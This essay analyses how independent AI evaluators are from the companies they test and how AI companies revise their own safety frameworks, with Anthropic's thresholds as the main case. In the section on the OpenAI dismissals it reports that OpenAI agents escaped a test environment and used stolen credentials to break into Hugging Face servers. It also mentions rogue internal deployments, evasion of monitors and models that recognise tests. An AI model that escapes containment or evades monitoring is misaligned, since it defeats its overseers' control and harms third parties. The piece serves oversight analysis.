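Apollo's team of six has four months at OpenAI. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms of the agreement in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the right to explain such limits publicly was an essential part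 of the agreement.

METR, the third group, can set its own priorities within OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. The fourth, Goodfire, studies the internal workings of models and will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. An offer to buy the evaluator raises the same concern as a job offer, on a much larger scale. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* does include provisions on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

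In its open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the AI Evaluator Forum asks that evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. It also asks that companies not own or govern their evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make any reward depend on the findings. These conditions would rule out the crudest forms of dependence, but a company could meet all of them and still choose its own evaluator.

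### What governments do and require

A government institute can pay its own testers, so companies have less financial influence over it. But public funding alone does not secure access to models or reveal what a company has chosen not to show. The AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, has usually relied on companies' agreement to see them before release. Governments also rely on the same small group of experts, as METR's work for the European AI Office illustrates.

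The European Union's AI Act goes further by allowing the Commission to evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and to request access that can include source code. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules with fines since August 2026. The company does not choose the examiner in these evaluations, so the Act already permits something like the assignment of auditors in Gujarat. It doesn't require the Commission to choose examiners by lot or to have a second team repeat the tests.

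In September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a law setting standards for "independent verification organizations" and another creating a registry of evaluators, according to the CalMatters article. Newsom also asked a panel of experts to recommend whether the state should require evaluators inside the companies building the most powerful systems, and whether it should define an adequate audit. Standards and a registry could keep out incompetent evaluators, but Gujarat's auditors were certified too, and they still wrote favorable reports for the plants that paid them.

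### The OpenAI dismissals

An evaluator inside a company depends on employees as well as executives, because employees know which logs are missing and which tests never ran. This is one reason a dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 attracted so much attention. In July, a group of OpenAI's agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

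On 9 October, OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". Its investigation found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details.

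The researchers dispute this. Korbak said that OpenAI's stated reason was how Korbak communicated with METR, although talking to METR was part of the job. In their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers said that Balesni, who worked with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable, had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes that OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. They also feared that how OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

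Outsiders can't settle which account is right, because the messages and the policies are not public. Both could also be true, since someone whose job is to talk to an evaluator could break a rule about sensitive information while doing it, and a company could enforce that rule more strictly when the information is embarrassing. To tell what happened, outsiders would need to know what the three shared and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches before.

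Whatever OpenAI's motive, the dismissals could make employees more careful about what they tell evaluators. Signs of this would be later evaluators getting fewer unprompted disclosures from staff and relying more on official documents. Apollo's agreement will make such a change harder for outsiders to see, because Apollo can't freely publish what employees say. The dismissals came more than a month after METR's report, so they can't have influenced it. Neither side has said that OpenAI got METR to alter a conclusion.

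### Has dependence changed any findings?

Bak-Coleman calls evaluations under AEF-1 clearly captured. Bak-Coleman's evidence consists of jobs, donors and gaps in the rules, which show how capture could happen. Evaluators' dependence on the companies is well documented, but no public evidence shows that a company's influence led an AI evaluator to a false conclusion.

METR has come closest to documenting an effect on its own work. It says that its need for good relationships with companies affected the design of its 2026 risk assessment, including the option to leave silently, and led it to set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions. METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim because it was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to our core assessment". It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and leaving out a weakly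 supported claim is often good practice. But it would be useful to know whether METR also left out flattering claims that were equally weak.

Other findings suggest that the companies haven't simply captured their evaluators. The same report concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not to make them very robust. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a researcher who worked inside Anthropic and got past its existing monitors without much trouble, although METR thought this would be very hard for current models. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that in December Apollo complained publicly that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, and that Apollo might therefore be unable to tell whether models can act against users. Evaluators who depended completely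 on the companies' goodwill would probably have kept quiet about these things, but these evaluators may still have left other bad news unpublished.

The lack of proof that payment biases AI evaluators is weak reassurance, because hardly anyone has tested for it properly. Duflo and colleagues could count false reports only because a second team measured the same chimneys, and AI evaluations rarely get a repeat check by a different group with the same access. There are also few evaluations to compare, since only a handful of companies build the most advanced models. If payment raised the chance of a favourable verdict from 50% to 80%, a study would need nearly 40 evaluations of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

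Evaluators have good reason to work closely with the companies they evaluate, because those who stay outside will be independent but may have little to report. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks appear while a company is using a model internally, and these risks depend on the company's monitors and procedures as well as on the model. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently.

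To illustrate this trade-off, suppose 30 of 100 models have a serious fault. An outsider with little access finds 6 of the faults and reports them all. An evaluator inside the company finds 24 but reports only 18 to protect the relationship.

| | Faults reported | Models with a clean report | Of these, models with a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider who reports everything | 6 | 94 | 24 (26%) |
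| Insider who holds back a quarter | 18 | 82 | 12 (15%) |

The insider is more useful, even though it is somewhat captured. But a reader who assumes that the insider reports every fault it finds will expect only 6 faulty models among 76 clean reports, or 8%, when the true figure is 15%. Close access is worth having as long as readers don't mistake it for independence. METR seems to have understood this early on, since *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR had not meant to claim to have audited anything or to provide meaningful accountability.

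### What AI evaluation could copy from Gujarat

Payment from a central pool would be the easiest part to copy. A state could charge each large developer a fee based on its revenue or computing power, and pay evaluators a flat rate that covers their work. The pool could also buy the computing time that evaluators now get free. This would suit Apollo, which wants evaluators to earn a proper wage, and would reduce METR's dependence on donors. But a secure income may not be enough. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires in which higher wages reduced corruption only when audits were reasonably likely.

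Random assignment is harder. Gujarat had many auditors who could all measure the same pollutants, whereas Goodfire and METR do quite different work. An evaluator also takes weeks to learn a company's systems, and has to start again if it is assigned to another company. A regulator could begin by drawing lots among the two or three groups qualified for a given task, and keep each assignment for two years. Companies could reasonably reject some people, for example because of a security risk or a link to a competitor, but they should have to tell the regulator why.

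Repeat checks might work better for some AI tests than for pollution. A plant's emissions can change within a fortnight, while a company can save the version of a model that an evaluator tested. A second group could rerun a fifth of the tests, chosen at random after the first group had submitted its results. Both groups would need enough runs to tell bias from noise. Rerunning a test wouldn't help much with a judgement such as "these monitors are probably good enough", but the second group could at least read the same evidence and write its verdict before seeing the first group's.

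Paying evaluators for accuracy would be risky because nobody has a reference answer for the chance of a rogue deployment, whereas the auditors in Gujarat had a measured quantity to match. If evaluators earned more by agreeing with the second group, both groups would have a reason to guess what the other would say. It would be safer to limit such pay to results that somebody can measure again, such as how often a model disables a monitor.

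All of this requires a regulator with some power over the company. A plant in Gujarat that failed to submit an audit could lose its water and electricity, but a company in a voluntary AI pilot can turn down an evaluator it doesn't like or leave without any announcement. The European Commission comes closest to having this kind of power over AI companies, since it can demand access and fine a company that refuses.

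These changes would do little about a shared outlook. A lottery among groups that read the same papers and fear the same failures will always pick a group with that outlook. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter asks companies to admit several evaluators with different expertise and let them publish where they disagree. A regulator could go further and include people from outside the field, such as bank examiners or nuclear inspectors. It could also have evaluators grade an old safety report again every year, with the company's name removed, as an anchor item.

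## Companies that revise their own safety limits

An outside evaluator can report that a model is dangerous, but the company that made it usually decides what to do next under its own safety framework. For example, if a model could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls for filters on the model's answers and protection against its theft. METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, Anthropic adopted one that September, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve companies that had one.

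A company writes its own safety framework, has to follow it, and judges whether it has done so. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate, and they also propose changes to the policy. The board approves the changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors. California now requires large developers to publish a framework and justify any material change to it, but they still choose their own limits.

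When a model reaches a safety limit, the company can hold the model back, add safeguards or move the limit. Whichever it chooses, it can then truthfully announce that the model is within its limits. But a company that moves the limit is like a thermostat whose dial drifts toward the temperature of the room.

### The Challenger seals

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of the booster rockets that two rubber rings should have sealed. The design did not permit any damage to these rings. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded a ring. They ran tests, worked out that a ring could lose more rubber than that and still seal, and accepted erosion up to the new figure. In 1985, gas got past the first ring on one flight, and on another it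 burned through the first ring and damaged the second. The shuttle returned safely each time, and engineers and managers kept finding reasons to treat the damage as acceptable.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term *normalisation of deviance* to describe how people in an organisation come to accept as normal something they would have counted as a warning under their own earlier standard. Vaughan found little rule-breaking. The engineers mostly followed procedure, did the tests and wrote down their reasons. On the night before the launch, engineers at the boosters' manufacturer argued against flying in such cold weather, but they struggled to show that the risk was worse than the risks everyone had already accepted.

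A run of safe flights was weak evidence that the shuttle was safe. Challenger's last flight was the 25th of the shuttle programme. If every launch had a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, the first 24 would all succeed about 38% of the time (0.96²⁴). The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the official inquiry, also objected to the claim that an O-ring eroded a third of the way through had a safety factor of three. The design called for no erosion at all, so the damage showed that the engineers didn't understand the joint.

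An AI company would repeat this pattern if it relaxed a safety limit because its models had reached the limit and nothing terrible had happened. But a company may also relax a limit because it has learned that the original was set in the wrong place, so the change alone isn't enough to show that the pattern has been repeated.

### What the companies changed

Anthropic records its changes and its reasons in the policy's own changelog. OpenAI gave its reasons for a 2025 rewrite in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), while Fortune (2025) and Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) compared the new rules with the old. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explained Google DeepMind's third version. These are the changes that matter most here:

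| Company and date | Old rule | New rule | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | A model able to copy itself and survive without people triggers stronger safeguards | It triggers more evaluation and faster preparation | The ability, at that level, doesn't need the stronger safeguards |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Full evaluation after three months of improvements to a model | After six months | The shorter interval favoured frequent tests over thorough ones |
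| OpenAI, April 2025 | No release above "medium" risk | Release at "high" with sufficient safeguards | Safety will depend increasingly on real-world safeguards |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Test models for persuasion | Restrict and monitor political uses instead | A sharper focus on the risks that matter most |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | No exception for what rivals release | OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | The field could change |
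| Anthropic, May 2025 | Security must stop most insiders, but not the most sophisticated ones working for a state | It need not stop any sophisticated insider | The threats at this level don't warrant it |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | No threshold for harmful manipulation | A threshold for it | To stay ahead of emerging risks |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | No training or release without adequate safeguards, whatever rivals do | Company plans, plus recommendations for the whole industry | A careful company that paused alone could leave the least careful in front |
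| Anthropic, July 2026 | Unclear whether AI-driven research counts as "dramatic acceleration" if overall progress is steady | It doesn't count | Steady progress may continue without speeding up |

OpenAI's change from "medium" to "high" was smaller than it looks. Its first framework scored a model's risk after safeguards, so a dangerous model could pass if the safeguards were good enough. The 2025 version classifies the capability first and then requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says that the sections on safeguards mostly don't specify what level of assurance is required, and so commit OpenAI to little.

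### Changes that followed new evidence

Anthropic's 2024 decision on self-copying models is probably a case of learning. In 2023, it set a threshold so that it would have one in place while it worked out what the threat was, and a year later it concluded that the threshold was too low. In the same revision, it also made the policy stricter by adding a threshold for models that could significantly speed up AI research. In March 2025, Anthropic added another for models that could help a moderately resourced state develop weapons.

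Anthropic had a second reason to lengthen the interval between evaluations. In a review of the policy's first year, it admitted that it had finished one round three days late, and said that the new policy's longer interval would resolve this. It had also promised tests that would give a warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in *effective compute* (computing power combined with the efficiency of the training methods) short of a dangerous level. Its tests in one area weren't designed to show this margin, and the new policy dropped the figure. Anthropic said that nobody could yet predict such a margin reliably, which may well be right. The lapses were minor, but Anthropic changed these rules partly because it had trouble keeping them.

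Google DeepMind's revisions have mostly added rules. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* lists autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research as the domains covered in May 2024. The second version, in February 2025, added ways to deal with models that deceive their developers. The third extended oversight of models used inside the company, according to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*. In April 2026, version 3.1 raised the security standard for misuse risks to cover insiders, well-resourced criminals and others. An analysis of that update, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, supports the higher standard but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with little outside accountability.

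The companies interpreted the evidence on persuasion differently. OpenAI stopped testing for persuasion in April 2025, and five months later Google DeepMind set its first threshold for models that could substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. They may have had different risks in mind, but at least one company must have based its change on more than the evidence.

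### Changes that followed competition

In its clause about rivals, OpenAI promises that before adjusting its requirements it will confirm that the risks have really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune interpreted the clause as covering even models in the highest category, "critical".

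The argument for such a clause is that a safeguard does less good if an equally dangerous model is freely available elsewhere. If a rival already sells a model that will explain how to make a weapon, a filter on OpenAI's model mostly sends people to the rival. The argument is weaker for risks that add up, because a second company whose agents escape from their test environments creates additional danger, whatever the first company has done.

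Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite went further. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. In the new version, Anthropic separates what it plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it can't commit to doing the latter alone. It reasoned that pausing while others carried on could leave the developers with the weakest protections in the lead. Anthropic changed the rule in response to a forecast, since it acknowledges in the policy that "this situation has not yet arisen".

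Anthropic has kept part of its old commitment. It will delay development until its own safety measures are good enough if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of its rivals, or strong evidence that all its closest rivals have strong safety measures. A company will rarely have such evidence about its competitors. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* argues that being honest about constraints is better than retaining commitments that nobody will follow, but raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

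If they did, standards could weaken throughout the industry without any company learning anything new about its models. That would be a serious problem, but a different one from a model changing its overseer.

### Changes made as a model neared the limit

OpenAI's decision on persuasion is harder to classify. Axios reports that its recent models had already reached "medium" for persuasion. Under the old rule, a "high" score would have blocked a release unless safeguards lowered the score. Dropping the persuasion test removed that obstacle. However, OpenAI's models were also close to "high" for biological risk, and it kept that category. In July 2025, it treated its ChatGPT agent as "high" for biology and added safeguards. If OpenAI had simply been clearing obstacles, it would have had at least as much reason to drop biology.

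On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the insider rule in one of its security standards. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it had placed under that standard. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level was large numbers of people misusing the model through its public products, and that the few employees able to steal it added little risk. The argument is reasonable, but given the timing, Anthropic may have relaxed a requirement it was about to fail. Or its staff may have discovered that the requirement was badly drafted when they first had to apply it, which is when people usually find such flaws. The changelog doesn't record whether Anthropic could have met the old wording, so it isn't clear which explanation is right.

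No change in the table is a proven case of an overseer adapting to its model. The best candidate is Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, which the company revised several times as its models approached it.

### A survey of sixteen staff

In early 2026, Anthropic's policy had a threshold called AI R&D-4, for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic. If a model crossed it, Anthropic would have to meet a certain level of security and make a written case that it had dealt with the risks of the model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic gave models difficult research tasks to show that they were still below the threshold.

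By the release of Claude Opus 4.6 that February, most of these tests had become too easy. In one, the model had to make a piece of machine learning code run faster. Anthropic estimated that a 300-fold speedup would take a human expert about 40 hours. The model achieved a 190-fold speedup with the company's standard tools and 427-fold with experimental ones. Anthropic concluded that most of its automated tests no longer helped to rule out that a model had reached the threshold, and said it would probably stop using them.

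The decision then rested mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. Anthropic asked them whether three months of work on better tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do it. Anthropic then asked the last five to clarify their answers. It reported that all five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection, and it recorded the result as 0 out of 16.

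METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found several problems with the staff survey. The lowest probability that staff could choose was "less than 50%", so all 16 could have thought there was a 40% chance and their answers would still have counted as reassuring. Staff could see from the survey's title and opening that their answers would help decide whether the stronger safeguards applied, and the key question sat under a heading about capabilities that Anthropic didn't expect to see. One of the five had never directly said that the model was below the threshold.

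Contacting only the people who gave worrying answers can bias a result even if nobody pressures them. Suppose 4 of the 16 really think the model could do the job, but 1 of those 4 and 3 of the other 12 misread the question and give the opposite answer. The first count is then 6 people who say it could, only 3 of whom meant it. Follow-up conversations with those 6 reduce the count to 3, which is one too low because nobody contacts the person who ticked "unlikely" by mistake.

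Staff who use a model every day may also change their idea of what an entry-level researcher does. Once the model writes most of the code, they may come to define the job as whatever the model still can't do, such as choosing a good experiment or working for a week from vague instructions. This would resemble how people widened their idea of a blue dot, but neither the system card nor METR's review tested for it. Anthropic declined to rely on one biology test because of a related danger, that gradual gains could have a "frog-boiling effect" and hide the moment when a model crosses an important line.

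Unlike in the Challenger case, Anthropic applied roughly the consequences of crossing the limit while denying that the model had crossed it. It called its argument for this denial "more tenuous than for any previous model", and it wrote the report on sabotage risks that crossing the limit would have required. The model already had the required security. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but it relied on its own tests and on months of public use without trouble, and considered the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate.

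In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz accepted the release but thought the system for making such decisions had broken down. He added that every other company's system was worse.

### The threshold Anthropic met

Anthropic had predicted in its system card that models in the near future could well cross the entry-level threshold. Less than three weeks after the release, it replaced the policy's structure in the February rewrite. The thresholds in the current version, in force since July, are much higher. Models must be able to replace *all* of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or AI must have roughly doubled the pace of progress. Anthropic's stated reason for the rewrite was competition, but the rewrite also removed a limit that its models were about to reach, and outsiders can't tell how much each factor influenced the decision. In partial compensation,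 Anthropic now publishes a report on such risks every three to six months, whether or not a model has crossed the limit.

Anthropic then changed its definition of doubling twice. In April, it clarified that it meant the pace of progress in AI capabilities, not the productivity of researchers. If a normal year brings a 3-fold increase in computing power and a 3-fold gain in efficiency, effective compute grows 9-fold, and a doubled pace would mean 81-fold growth (9 × 9). In July, Anthropic added that AI's contribution doesn't count if it only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere. For example, if progress would have fallen to half its usual pace without AI tools, and the tools bring it back to normal, the threshold isn't met, even though AI has doubled the pace from what it would have been. The reason for this change is sound, since the danger is progress that feeds on itself and keeps accelerating,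 but the change still makes the threshold harder to reach.

A month later, Anthropic reported that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the report's private version, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then. On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

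Anthropic declared the limit reached when it could have kept arguing about the 1.97 figure, which counts against the simplest charge, that it changed the limit to avoid reaching it. But it had already reduced what it would have to do once the limit was reached. Under the 2025 policy, a dramatic acceleration of AI progress required at least the next level of security, meant to stop a foreign state from stealing the model. The 2026 policy lists protection of roughly that strength among its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic itself plans to research ambitious security measures, keep and analyse records of all critical AI development, and test its models and safeguards more thoroughly. The two policies define acceleration differently, so it isn't certain that the old rule would have applied in November.

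Anthropic has also held models back without a rule that clearly required it. Johnson's (2026) *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, published by CyberScoop at the end of November, reports that the company delayed a release because its filters against misuse weren't yet good enough for a more capable model. It also restricted staff use of the model. Chief executive Dario Amodei said the delay could be longer if progress was unsatisfactory by January. The company raised its demands as the model improved, which is the opposite of what happened with the shuttle's seals, but the same people who chose the delay can also end it.

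### Why companies say they must revise

The companies defend these revisions by saying that they wrote the first rules before anyone knew what the dangerous models would look like. Anthropic said in 2024 that tests chosen in advance may miss new risks or be stricter than the real danger warrants, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. For example, Opus 4.6 sped up code more than an expert could in a week, yet staff reported that it struggled to change its plans when it learned something new, so a rule that equated the coding test with a researcher's job would have been wrong.

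This argument justifies replacing a test much better than it justifies weakening a safeguard. If a coding test turns out to be a poor measure of research ability, the company needs a better measure, but the test's failure doesn't show how secure a model should be once it can do research. The 2024 change on self-copying models does concern the safeguard, but Anthropic claimed to have learned something about the danger itself. The February 2026 rewrite rests on a different argument, about rivals, which would apply even if the original rules had been perfectly drafted.

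### Limits fixed in advance

A company could therefore fix a safeguard in advance but leave the test for when it applies open to revision. It might promise to guard against a foreign state stealing any model that can replace its junior researchers, and let its staff improve the test for such models. When they propose a new test, they could also run it on old models. If last year's model failed the old test and passes the new one, the company should have to explain why.

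A framework could also let stricter rules take effect at once but make looser ones wait six months. Anthropic's original rule on insiders would then still have applied to Claude Opus 4, and the entry-level threshold would have stayed in force until late August 2026. The company would sometimes have to obey a bad rule for half a year. That could be expensive, though less so if it reviewed its rules well before its models approached the limits.

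A company that can rewrite its framework can also rewrite any fixed limit in it, including the six-month delay, however carefully it is drafted. The promise makes a change politically harder, because everybody can see the company breaking it, but doesn't prevent the change.

### Published reasons

Anthropic's changelog made much of the sorting above possible, and the other companies should publish one too. But some of its entries contain little detail. In May 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern", which could mean a stricter rule or a looser one, so readers have to compare the two versions to find out.

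NASA's engineers also wrote down their reasons, so an explanation doesn't guarantee a sound decision. Outsiders would learn more if each change came with a list of existing models that the old and new rules would treat differently, and a statement of how close the newest model was to the old limit. For the change on insiders, they would have learned more from one sentence on whether Anthropic already met the old requirement than from the whole argument about threats. The companies could also ask whether the people who wrote the old rule would have accepted how each change came about, as one might ask about a rater's new criteria.

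### Outside approval

None of the three frameworks gives an outsider a veto over changes, though since April 2026 Anthropic's trust has been able to demand an external review of a risk report and has had to approve the reviewer. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the trust hadn't demanded a review of the August report, but METR did review part of it under a separate arrangement. These reviewers judge whether Anthropic has described its risks correctly, and Anthropic doesn't need their consent under the policy to change the limits. They also face the same pressures as any evaluator who needs to be invited back. In METR's related *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

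Law can restore a limit that a company has dropped. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets Californian and European rules. The framework covers harmful manipulation, which is closely related to the persuasion risk OpenAI had stopped testing for a year earlier. OpenAI had to address harmful manipulation because the European code of practice names it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes American legislation with compulsory risk assessments, audits and limits on how fast AI may improve itself. Such a law would also bind Anthropic's rivals, which would remove much of the company's stated reason for giving up its unilateral commitment.

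The loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 suggests what such approval would need. Insulating foam had damaged its wing during launch, and it broke up on its return to Earth. Foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights, and NASA had come to treat it as a maintenance problem, despite the reforms that followed Challenger. The investigators recommended that every waiver of a technical requirement need approval from an independent engineering authority with no responsibility for the schedule or the budget. Anthropic's chief executive and its board, who propose and approve changes to its policy, are responsible for both. The trust is further removed from those responsibilities, and Anthropic could give it a veto over any change that loosens a limit while remaining free to tighten its rules at any time.
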